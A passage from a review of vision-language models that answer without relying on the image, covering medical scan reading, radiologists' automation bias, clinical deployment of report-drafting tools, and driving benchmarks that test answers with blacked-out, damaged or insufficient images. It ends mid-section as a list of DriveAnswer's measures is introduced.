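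The last row shows a serious drawback for a method that rewards changed answers, and the team acknowledges it. CORAL learned to change its answer for similar images during training, but it kept its answer more often than the original model when the image was scrambled. Its accuracy also rose more without an image (16 points) than with one (7 points). Some of that may only be CORAL guessing where the original model declined to answer. Either way, the results don't show that CORAL depends on the image more than the original model does.

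CORAL's training images came from PMC-VQA, PathVQA and SLAKE, which are also three of the four test benchmarks. Accuracy rose most on PMC-VQA, by 15 points, and fell by 5 points on PathVQA, a drop that could be chance. VQA-RAD is the fairest test because it supplied no hard negatives. Accuracy there rose by 6 points, with an interval from −6 to +18, but the share of questions CORAL got wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one fell significantly, by 14 points. CORAL also gives no explanation with its answers, so a doctor would have no stated reasons to check.

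### Marked boxes and heat maps

Some systems show a reader where to look. *AURA* (2025) describes an AI agent for chest X-rays that uses the model MAIRA-2 to write reports and link the findings to boxes or outlines on the image. A radiologist can check the marked spot and reject the finding if nothing is there. This doesn't help with findings the model missed, because they aren't marked.

A correct box shows that the model can locate the finding, or at least the place where such findings usually are. It doesn't show that the model based its answer on that part of the image rather than on a shortcut. A model could answer that the heart is enlarged because the question's wording makes this likely, then draw an accurate box around the heart, which is in roughly the same position on most X-rays. It could also infer a pneumothorax from a chest drain and mark the upper part of the lung on that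 side, which might be the right place.

An evaluator could test whether the answer depends on the region the model boxed by covering or erasing that region and asking again. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with boxes drawn by a radiologist. AURA already has a tool that edits disease on an X-ray, which might work for this test, although its developers list it as a separate function from the marked reports.

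Training a model to draw boxes also requires people to draw them first, which is slow. A model trained on boxes as inexact as the ones in that audit could learn the same errors.

A heat map colours an image by how much each area contributed to a score inside the model. One common method, Grad-CAM, estimates how small changes in the image encoder's internal features would affect the score for a given answer. It needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders usually can't apply it to a closed model. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* points out that such methods measure attribution and don't test whether the answer depends on an area. Even if a tumour is bright on the heat map, the model might give the same answer without it, using evidence elsewhere in the image. Heat maps are also coarse, so a patch that covers the edge of a collapsed lung may cover the drain beside it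 too.

*Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty* (Song, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate check that can audit any VLM's responses by looking for visual evidence in the image. It could catch reported findings that aren't there. Like a box, though, it would not show whether the model used the evidence.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

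Asadi and colleagues recommend a check that runs while a system is in use, comparing the model's answer with the one it gives when the image is withheld. Two of the lead researchers also built a system that does this. AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026) combines three small VLMs, one each for ECGs, heart ultrasound and heart MRI, with a program that coordinates them and checks their answers:

1. The program rephrases the question three times, sends each version to the model with the image, and compares the answers.
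2. It sends the question again without the image. If the model is about as confident as before, the program flags the answer as a possible mirage.
3. It calculates a confidence score from how well the rephrased versions agree and how much the answers with and without the image differ. If the score is low, the system declines to answer or adds a warning.

AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for the whole system, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asadi and colleagues report that the three models inside the system still produce mirages at rates comparable to frontier models, and they credit the check with removing these mirages while preserving diagnostic accuracy.

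If the team measured this rate by withholding images, as in Phantom-0, a result near zero follows almost directly from the design. The queries "with" and "without" the image then have the same input, so the answers should match and the program should flag them. Ordinary software could also detect a missing file. Detecting when a model has ignored a real scan would be a harder test of the check.

A program that compares a model's answers with and without the image could raise false alarms when the scan shows what the question already suggested. Suppose a model answers No when asked about a pneumothorax without an X-ray, and answers No again after correctly reading a healthy patient's X-ray. If the program compared only the final answers, it would flag the second No even though the model had read the image correctly. Comparing full descriptions or confidence should reduce the problem, because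 a model should be more confident after seeing clear lungs than it was without an image.

The check could also miss real failures. A model that refuses whenever the image is missing will always give different answers with and without it, even if it answers from the language prior whenever it receives a scan. A model that relies on chest drains will also pass, since removing the image removes the drain too.

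Replacing the image with another patient's is a better test than removing it. *ECG Mirage* (2026) tests models that predict admission to intensive care, or clinical deterioration, from a patient's records and an ECG. It compares the errors each model makes when given the patient's own ECG, no ECG, and the ECG of a patient who had a different outcome. The paper uses the term "ECG confusion" for a model that does better with the right ECG than with none, but no better than with the wrong one. Testing such a model only with and without the ECG would show that the ECG helps, but not that another patient's ECG helps at least as much.

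All these checks take extra time and computing. MARCUS needs at least four queries where an ordinary system needs one, and comparing with other patients' images would add more. *Mirage Probes* tests whether signals inside the model can be used to detect responses that resemble mirages, in which case one query could be enough. But the researchers label their examples by comparing responses with and without the image, so a detector trained on those labels could have the same weaknesses as that comparison.

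AshleyLab also says that its last training stage, which rewards only correct multiple-choice answers, reduces mirages and improves the models' ability to refuse. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that such a reward would have the opposite effect. Testing the same models with shuffled images before and after that stage would help resolve the disagreement.

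## How a misread scan reaches a patient

A misread scan harms a patient only if nobody corrects the error before someone acts on it. In most hospital uses, the last check is a doctor who can see both the image and the model's output. That check is weaker when the output looks normal, and in some uses nobody compares the output with the image.

### The draft and the radiologist who signs it

When a VLM drafts a report, the radiologist opens the scan with the findings already written, compares them with the image, edits the text and signs it. The doctor who ordered the scan may read only the signed text.

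Invented findings are easier for the radiologist to catch than missed ones. If the model has invented a mass in the right lung, the draft contains a sentence that the radiologist can check against one place in the image. If it has missed a pneumothorax, the draft reads "No pneumothorax", as it would for a patient without one. To catch the error, the radiologist has to search the whole image as if there were no draft.

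Radiologists are fairly good at finding errors when asked to look for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports that contained planted errors, such as omissions and swapped sides. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents found 80.0%. In daily work, though, they may catch fewer, because their task is to read the scan and most of a good draft report is correct.

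### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

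| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion correct | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare readers' results with correct and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the system was simulated, so the study measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use.

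AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham study, published in July 2026, that compared each reader's performance with and without a commercial AI tool. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with the tool, which marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The set included 14 cancers the tool had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had falsely flagged.

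On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. They had seen the mammograms before, which should have helped them the second time, if anything. Eye tracking also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on these cases, which suggests that the readers searched less thoroughly where the tool had marked nothing.

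False alarms had the opposite effect. On those 14 normal mammograms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one published example, the tool wrongly marked three regions, but only two of the ten readers wrongly marked a region when using it, compared with six when unaided. The tool had given its marks scores of only 35, 35 and 10, and readers may have found these low scores reassuring.

A developer could set the tool to mark more regions so that it misses fewer cancers, but readers took longer when it marked more. The median reading time was 25 seconds when the tool marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more regions. The study is small. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that it tested one company's software on readers with little experience of working with AI.

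AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another experiment, in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, with the recommendations, and with both the recommendations and heat maps. The article reports that the radiologists followed wrong advice uncomfortably often.

The most reassuring evidence comes from a randomised crossover trial in pathology, described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Each pathologist worked both with and without AI, and the odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high with it. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and pathologists adopted its error in 12 of those 120 (10%). That share would be higher if it counted only cases the pathologist could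 diagnose correctly without help, but the harm was still small compared with the benefit.

Neither result is clearly the better guide to hospital practice. In both mammography experiments where researchers chose or altered the AI's output, readers saw far more errors than a good product would make, which could exaggerate the total harm. But readers who see an error only once in 50 cases may become less watchful than readers who see one in every three or four.

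### Experiments with drafted reports

Unlike a mark on an image, a draft report states in plain sentences that the rest of the scan is normal. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers (one radiologist and two residents) reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a draft or from a standard template that describes a normal scan. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports, and the team had it insert one to three errors in half of them. The median reporting time was 435 seconds with a draft and 573 with the template. Clinically significant errors averaged 0.27 per report with a draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

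Those averages amount to about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. Only about half of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. The comparison may also favour the drafts. The template already contains "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax", but the reader knows nobody has looked at the scan yet. The platform also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, but when the draft missed a finding, the normal sentence remained without a highlight. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

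In a study of AIRead, a Korean model that drafts chest X-ray reports, five radiologists read 758 X-rays. Drafts saved an average of 14 seconds per X-ray and raised sensitivity for some findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. But radiologists can improve on average and still do worse on the findings that the model misses. Checking for this requires comparing how often they catch those same findings with and without the draft, as in the Nottingham study.

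Asking radiologists whether an AI draft misled them is a poor way to measure bias, because a radiologist who misses a finding because the draft omits it has no way of knowing. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) gave expert radiologists a model's report and full reasoning, which saved them time and sometimes pointed out details they had overlooked. It measured bias with a survey statement that the AI had not biased the reader towards incorrect conclusions.

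### What a lower catch rate costs

Suppose 20 patients have a critical finding and the model misses 8 of them, like the cautious reader in the earlier pneumothorax example. For illustration, assume a radiologist would catch 90% of those 8 unaided, but only 60% after seeing a draft report that lists the scan as normal. The second row of the table replaces these assumed rates with the median sensitivities from the Nottingham study.

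| Catch rates | Caught unaided | Caught with AI | Missed unaided, of 8 | Missed with AI, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 90% | 60% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Nottingham medians | 71% | 39% | 2.3 | 4.9 |

With the assumed rates, the draft raises the number of misses among these 8 patients from 0.8 to 3.2. But the model also found the other 12, some of which the radiologist might have overlooked. If an unaided radiologist catches 90% of all 20 findings, 2 patients go undiagnosed. If the radiologist accepts every finding in the draft and catches 60% of the rest, 3.2 patients go undiagnosed, so the draft makes the overall result worse despite helping with the 12.

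A better model would reverse this. If it misses m of the 20 findings, the number left after the radiologist's review is

0.4 × m

which is below 2 only when m is below 5. Under these assumptions, then, a model needs a sensitivity above 75% before its drafts reduce the number of missed findings. If radiologists still caught 80% of the findings that the draft omits, even the model that misses 8 would help, since only 1.6 would remain. A benchmark can measure m, but only an experiment with readers can measure the catch rate.

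### A scan that waits in the queue

A triage tool reads scans as they arrive and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's worklist. Aidoc (2026) sells one for abdominal CT that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. It uses the same architecture as the company's report-drafting software. The order of the worklist matters most where there is a backlog. Mall and colleagues cite a 32% shortfall of consultant radiologists in the United Kingdom.

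If the tool misses a finding, the radiologist still reads the scan, but later. Suppose each scan takes five minutes to read and nine are ahead of the patient's, so the radiologist would normally reach it after 45 minutes. If the tool flags 12 newer scans during that time and moves them ahead, the patient's wait grows to 105 minutes. A false alarm delays other patients in the same way, by moving a scan ahead of theirs.

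Until then, the radiologist sees the scan only as another unflagged line in a list. The doctor treating the patient is best placed to notice the problem, because they can see that the patient is getting worse and phone the radiology department. When the radiologist opens the scan, the missing flag could also make them search less carefully, as the missing marks seem to have done in the Nottingham study.

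### An image lost between two programs

Before anyone reads the result, a scan may pass through separate programs that store it, select and convert the images, and send them to the model. If the image is lost along the way, the model may produce a mirage, describing a scan it never received and sometimes reporting an urgent finding. If the software attaches another patient's scan, the model may describe that scan correctly.

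A radiologist who has the real scan open can catch either mistake if the draft disagrees with the scan. When the model invents clear lungs for a patient whose lungs are clear, the draft looks correct and the fault goes unnoticed. The same fault then produces a normal draft for the next patient, who has a pneumothorax. Programs are better able than people to catch this because they can count the images the model received, compare the patient and study numbers, and stop if anything is missing.

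The risk is greater when the next reader is another program. An agent that summarises findings or books follow-up appointments may receive only the text, with no image to check it against. Even an agent with access to the image may accept a false finding. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, gave an imaging agent a false finding after it had stated its own, so that it had to revise or defend its answer. Its response depended on who had supposedly supplied the false finding, although the team cautions that the comparison did not fully isolate the effect of the source. An error could therefore spread more easily if it is attributed to a source the agent tends to believe.

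### A patient with a scan and a chatbot

A patient who uploads a scan to a chatbot usually can't check the answer. They may have only a photograph of the screen, or one image from a CT scan that contains hundreds. If the chatbot invents a tumour, they will probably see a doctor, who can correct the error after some needless worry. A missed finding, such as a fracture, is more dangerous and also less likely to reach a doctor, because the patient may put off seeing one.

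More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI announced a dedicated space for sharing medical records, as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). It is much less clear how many of these people upload scans and what happens to them afterwards, and the main studies used written scenarios.

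In one study, people who discussed a scenario with a chatbot identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step, such as going to the emergency room. Their wording affected the chatbot's advice. When one user described "the worst headache I've ever had", the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room, but when another described the same case less dramatically, it recommended aspirin.

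Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each under 16 conditions. Ta Nea's *Μελέτη-βόμβα* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and misjudged 35% of non-urgent cases. When the prompt said that friends or relatives had played down the symptoms, its recommendations shifted strongly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7). A reassuring remark typed beside an uploaded X-ray might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test that.

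OpenAI told KIOS that the Mount Sinai study doesn't reflect how people really use ChatGPT, and that the other study used an older version. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use such tools because many have poor access to care and the advice is much better than none. For scans, that argument is strongest where no radiologist is available. If a radiologist has reported on the scan, the patient can ask the chatbot to explain the report rather than to read the image again.

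### Which systems are in clinical use

Of the FDA's 1,430 authorisations of AI devices, 1,094 are for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Most radiology tools detect one kind of finding and write no report. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports that in September 2026 the agency cleared software that detects and locates several chest abnormalities. It is reportedly one of the first such products built on a foundation model (a large model trained for many tasks).

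South Korea has gone further and approved models that draft reports. It approved the first, AIRead-CXR, by April 2026 (The Biotech Review, *Beyond the Headline*). In June it approved M4CXR, which also drafts chest X-ray reports (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*). M4CXR's developer signed a supply contract with a 1,050-bed university hospital in September (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Supplies AI X-Ray Report Generation Solution*).

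Korean specialists had been more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports* surveyed 20 thoracic radiologists after they tried such software on 60 cases. They reached a positive consensus only for health screening, according to jryoungw's summary of the survey in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*. For that use, they considered the drafts reliable, and appropriate in hospitals where a radiologist validates every report. They reached no such consensus for emergency rooms or intensive care, where critical findings are more common.

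In the United States, several report-drafting systems have FDA Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds up review but isn't clearance. Aidoc received it in June 2026 for software that drafts chest X-ray reports, and Harrison.ai followed in November. The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), notes that only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate generative devices.

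However, American radiologists already use such drafts on a large scale under a research protocol. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* reports that the company's investigational models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams by 22 October 2026, and were adding more than 37,000 a day. On 237,905 older exams, the models detected about 40% more confirmed findings on average across 50 conditions. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each report found a clinically significant error in 3.7% of the models' drafts for bone, joint and abdominal X-rays, compared with 6.5% of the radiologists' original reports.

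If these company figures are accurate, the drafts are at least as good as the reports they would replace. But even at a 3.7% error rate, 37,000 of every million drafts would contain a significant error for radiologists to catch. Mosaic measured these error rates on unedited drafts and on reports written without AI. For radiologists working with the drafts, it reports efficiency gains of 27% on CT and 31% on X-rays, but no error rate for the signed reports. Radiologists could be saving time by typing less or by searching the images less. Mosaic monitors how often they change the drafts and how quickly they sign, which could reveal over-reliance.

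### Harm, near misses and laboratory findings

Incident reports show that AI devices have been involved in harm. *From model failure to system harm* cites a review of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% (about 43) involved actual harm, 9% involved consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% (about 11) involved near misses. These are shares of reports, not of patients, and many of the devices aren't VLMs. The reports can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many patients the devices served or how many incidents went unreported.

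Records of adverse events are also poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's adverse event database, on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. It found that much of the information was missing, vague or misleading, and that the reports included nothing about the data developers had used to train and test their models. A hospital couldn't use such records to learn whether a model fails on patients like its own.

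Chatbot errors are even less likely to be recorded, since there is usually no hospital to file a report. In *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, CBS News (2026) describes a man who says the chatbot's advice nearly killed him. That is an allegation about medical advice in general, not a documented case of a misread scan.

No patient's care depended on the readers' answers in the laboratory experiments on automation bias, or on the head CT report in Google's 2024 paper on its Med-Gemini models, where a model made a well-known error. The report mentions the "basilar ganglia", a structure that does not exist. The phrase mixes up the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain, with the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. Google's researchers missed the error, although it was in plain view. A radiologist would probably have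 understood what the model meant, so the wording itself might have done little harm.

A missed finding is harder to trace than a strange word. If the model omits a small tumour and the radiologist signs the draft unchanged, the draft and the final report match, so the hospital has nothing to investigate or record as an incident until a later scan shows the tumour and someone looks back at the first one. Harrison.ai says it has processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents reported, but that record would not include missed findings that no one has discovered. To find these errors sooner, a hospital has to give a sample of scans with signed reports to a second radiologist who hasn't seen the drafts.

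## Driving models that answer without sufficient visual evidence

A model can also score well on a driving benchmark without using the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that "going ahead" was the correct answer to 78.6% of DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about the next movement of the car carrying the cameras.

The team built a benchmark called DriveBench to measure how far driving models depend on the image. It has 1,261 questions about 200 moments from DriveLM, which the team selected to make the answers more balanced. The questions cover perception (is that car turning?), prediction, planning, and the behaviour of the camera car. Each of the 12 models answered in 17 settings: with the original images, with 15 kinds of damage such as fog, motion blur and lost frames, and with black images, which leave only the text. Together with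 extra questions about the damage itself, this makes 20,498 questions and answers, all based on the same 200 moments.

### Accuracy with black images

The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for the seven models that Xie and colleagues compare in this way. Perception questions have three options (going ahead, turning left, turning right) and behaviour questions have four.

| Model | Perception, real / black images | Behaviour, real / black images |
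|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% / 59.5% | 25.5% / 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% / 58.5% | 36.5% / 40.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% / 56.5% | 30.0% / 23.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% / 50.0% | 32.5% / 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% / 34.5% | 33.5% / 24.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% / 17.5% | 26.5% / 30.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% / 23.5% | 23.0% / 36.5% |

Human volunteers, who saw the real images, answered 93.3% of the perception questions and 69.5% of the behaviour questions correctly. The images therefore contain most of the information needed for the perception questions, yet GPT-4o did equally well on those questions with black images as with real ones.

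Xie and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed. Its score of exactly 50% implies that about half of the perception questions still have that answer, even after balancing. That makes 50% a better baseline than the 33% expected from guessing among three options. GPT-4o scored only about nine points above this baseline, with or without the images. Those nine points may come from the wording of the questions, which name the camera and give the object's position in the frame. When asked about an object at position (480, 520) without the image, one model reasoned that a point near the centre was probably a vehicle on the road, and so probably going ahead.

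The behaviour results are weaker evidence of reliance on text, because these models could hardly do the task even with real images. GPT-4o scored 25.5% with real images, about what guessing among four options would give, so blacking out the images would not be expected to lower its score. With 200 questions, each score also has a margin of error of about six or seven points.

On perception, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B scored well below chance when the images were black. A model that declined to pick an option would score like this, as GPT-4o did on the medical questions that clinicians judged to need the image. If Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B also declined, they handled the missing visual evidence best, even though their scores dropped the most.

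GPT-4o's 59% is harder to excuse because the way the questions were selected should have helped it. In the paper's January 2025 version, Xie and colleagues say they removed turns that a single frame can't show and favoured questions GPT-4o could interpret.

### A grader that rewards plausible text

Many driving questions are open-ended, so another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared each written answer with a reference and scored it out of 100 using a rubric. On the planning questions, which make up 600 of the 1,261, GPT-4o averaged 75.8 points with the real images and 73.2 with black ones. On the prediction questions, it averaged 51.3 with the real images and 49.1 with black ones. Planning advice such as "slow down and keep a safe distance" suits almost any street, so a model can give it without seeing the image.

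Vague answers can still earn points. In one example, the reference answer listed a cyclist and a red light among the important objects, but simulated water splashes obscured the images. GPT-4o listed vehicles, traffic signals and a wet road, but not the cyclist, and received 60 points, 25 of them for clarity and grammar. Qwen2-VL also received 60 points for a list of vehicles, traffic lights and pedestrians "who may cross the road", which would fit most city streets.

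The grader also scored correct answers too low when they came without explanations. The human volunteers answered 93.3% of the perception questions correctly but averaged only 47.7 points because they picked an option and wrote nothing. Scores also depended on how much information about the scene the grader received. One answer scored 86 points when the grader had only the reference answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well.

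LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 13 to 19 points lower on planning without the images. Four other models scored higher without them, including Dolphins, which was trained for driving. GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested, had the most similar scores with and without images across all four tasks.

### Damaged images

A model may keep its score on damaged images because it can still read them or because it was not using them in the first place. Averaged over the 15 kinds of damage, GPT-4o's perception score barely moved (35.4 to 35.3 points), while the volunteers' fell from 47.7 to 38.3. But GPT-4o scored 36.5 with black images, so its stable score is no evidence that it could read the damaged ones.

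When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, most models became less accurate because they more often replied that they couldn't tell. The team concludes that models notice damage but don't report it unless prompted, but a model could decline because the question mentioned the damage, without having noticed it in the image. Asking models to identify the damage is a better test. GPT-4o was right 40% of the time on average. Qwen2-VL-7B recognised 77% of the weather effects but correctly answered only 23% of the questions about sensor failures, some of which asked how many cameras had failed.

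Damaged images can also mislead a model. When frames had artificial motion blur, GPT-4o tended to predict that the car was driving fast. In one published example, this happened to match the reference answer and the grader awarded 100 points, although the same blur would have suggested the same speed if the car had been moving slowly. When some frames were missing, LLaVA-NeXT and a model trained on DriveLM described objects that none of the remaining images showed.

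Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, set out to measure such omissions and inventions directly. They blurred, darkened or partly covered street scenes from Cityscapes, a public set of labelled city images, at three strengths each. Models then had to describe the scene, say whether particular road users were present, and judge whether it was safe to proceed. Two of the measures concern the objects a model names:

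- The *critical omission rate* is the share of images for which a model leaves out at least one kind of safety-critical object that is present, such as pedestrians, cyclists or traffic signs.
- The *hallucination rate* is the share of the kinds of object a model names that aren't in the scene, averaged over all images.

Suppose a scene contains a car, a pedestrian, a cyclist and a traffic sign, and a model names a car, a pedestrian, a traffic sign and a bus. The image counts as an omission because the model left out the cyclist, and it would count the same if the model had named nothing. The hallucination rate for this image is 25%, because one of the four objects the model named is not in the scene.

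Cheng and Li report that models left out pedestrians and traffic signs, invented objects and gave inconsistent safety judgements, even when damage to the images only moderately affected standard vision software. They measured this effect with a segmentation program, which labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. If the program's score doesn't predict what a VLM will report, a developer can't use that score to show that the VLM is safe in bad light. The effect wasn't always moderate, though. Darkening the images lowered the program's score from 77 to 73 (out of 100) at the mildest setting, but to 48 and 26 at the stronger ones.

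The omission measure is also strict, because a model describing a street may leave out a sign that it would identify if asked, and a rectangle over a quarter of the image may hide the pedestrian completely. CLIP and SigLIP can't write descriptions, so they picked a fixed number of object types for every image, which makes some errors unavoidable. The increase from clean to damaged images is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

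### Changing the weather or the wording

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, varied either the weather in the image or the wording of the question, but not both at once. They tested six open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. A typical question is whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The images come from nuScenes and BDD100K, another public driving dataset, and a program derived the correct answers from the datasets' labels.

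The table gives results for the questions about adverse weather. The column of balanced accuracy is the mean of the two columns before it.

| Model | Accuracy | Right when the answer is yes | Right when the answer is no | Balanced accuracy | Answers changed by new weather | Negated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 32.6% | 44.2% |
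| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | 75.9% | 34.2% | 73.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 27.9% | 52.2% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% | 66.8% | 39.3% | 48.6% |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% | 64.8% | 28.1% | 43.2% |
| Moondream-2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% | 61.3% | 13.4% | 36.6% |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same accuracy but make very different errors. PaliGemma is about equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, while SmolVLM misses more than half of the cases where the answer is yes. If the question is whether the driver should slow down, SmolVLM's errors are more dangerous.

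Gangisetty and colleagues emphasise a bias towards answering yes, but their results support this mainly for Moondream. InternVL3 leaned towards yes on the weather questions but not on a second set about junctions. On a third set, drawn from nuScenes, every model except Moondream did better when the correct answer was no. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy there, 78.8%, but was right on only 51.3% of the questions whose answer was yes. Judging by its scores, about three quarters of the correct answers were no, so always answering no would have scored about 75%, more than the other five models did.

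All six models did better on night scenes than on clear daytime scenes. The team suggests that many actions, such as switching on headlights, are appropriate at night, so a model that favours answering yes scores higher. This fits Moondream, which scored 80.2% at night and 36.6% in clear daylight, but not SmolVLM, which strongly favours no and still did ten points better at night. Darkness may simply be easy to recognise. There were also only 17 night scenes.

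To test whether answers respond to the weather, the team added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes. On average, the models changed 29% of their answers. Gangisetty and colleagues call this limited sensitivity, but an unchanged answer may well be correct. Snow can change whether a driver should slow down, for example, but not whether there is a traffic light. It is hard to tell whether 29% is too low without knowing how many answers should have changed. PaliGemma changed the most answers and was far from the most accurate, so some of its changes were probably mistakes. The audit of chest radiographs avoided this problem by comparing swaps that should change the answer with swaps that shouldn't.

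The altered images are another weakness, because Stable Diffusion, the image generator that added the snow, can change other details of a street at the same time. Some of the reported figures also look odd. InternVL3's overall rate of 27.9% is lower than each of its rates for fog, rain and snow, so it can't be their average.

The results on negation are more convincing. The team added "not" to each question, which reversed the correct answer, and five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%. A model that ignored the "not" would repeat its original answer and be wrong wherever it had been right before. If LLaVA-OneVision had always done this, it would have scored about 22% on the negated questions. It scored 44.2%, so it seems to have accounted for the "not" only some of the time. Qwen2.5-VL lost less than three points, which shows that a model of this size can handle such questions.

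Rewording a question without changing its meaning had less effect, at least on the weather questions, where the models were 78.5% to 87.1% consistent. On the nuScenes questions, consistency was only 55% to 61%. If consistency was measured between two wordings at a time, these scores are poor, because two coin flips would agree half the time. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on the nuScenes questions but also the least consistent, and it handled only 56.8% of the negated ones correctly.

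At junctions, five of the models answered 78% to 87% of the perception questions correctly, but 34% to 57% of the hazard questions. The team concludes that the models perceive a scene better than they judge it. That is plausible, and InternVL3's score of 80.9% on hazards shows that the questions are answerable. But the correct answers to some of these questions come from the team's own rules for combining several labels, so some answers marked wrong may only conflict with a debatable rule. Testing human drivers on the same questions would help show whether the low scores come from poor judgment or from the rules.

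Larger models could do much better on all of these tests. None of the six is a frontier model, and the largest has 8 billion parameters.

### The same question with less evidence

A black image removes all the evidence, but a model in traffic more often has part of what it needs. The image may show a car clearly, but with no earlier frame to show whether the car is moving, or the view needed to answer the question may come from another camera. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduces DriveAnswer, a benchmark for this situation.

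DriveAnswer has 20,151 questions about scenes from nuScenes. Each question comes in two versions with the same wording and the same underlying facts. The full version includes the camera views and moments needed to answer. The reduced version leaves out at least one of these views or moments, so the correct response is to abstain. The images are undamaged. About 60% of the reduced versions still show all the objects in the question, so a model can't succeed just by checking whether the objects are visible.

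One of the published pairs asks whether a pedestrian is stationary or moving throughout a sequence. The full version shows the pedestrian at several moments. The reduced version doesn't show enough of the sequence to tell. Suppose the pedestrian is moving. These are some of the possible results:

| Answer, full version | Answer, reduced version | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Abstains | Success |
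| Moving | Moving | Failure: answered without sufficient evidence |
| Abstains | Abstains | Failure: abstained despite sufficient evidence |
| Stationary | Abstains | Failure: wrong answer |

In the second row, the model gives the pedestrian's state correctly both times. An ordinary benchmark would mark both answers correct, even though the second was a guess.

Nguyen and colleagues report the following measures:

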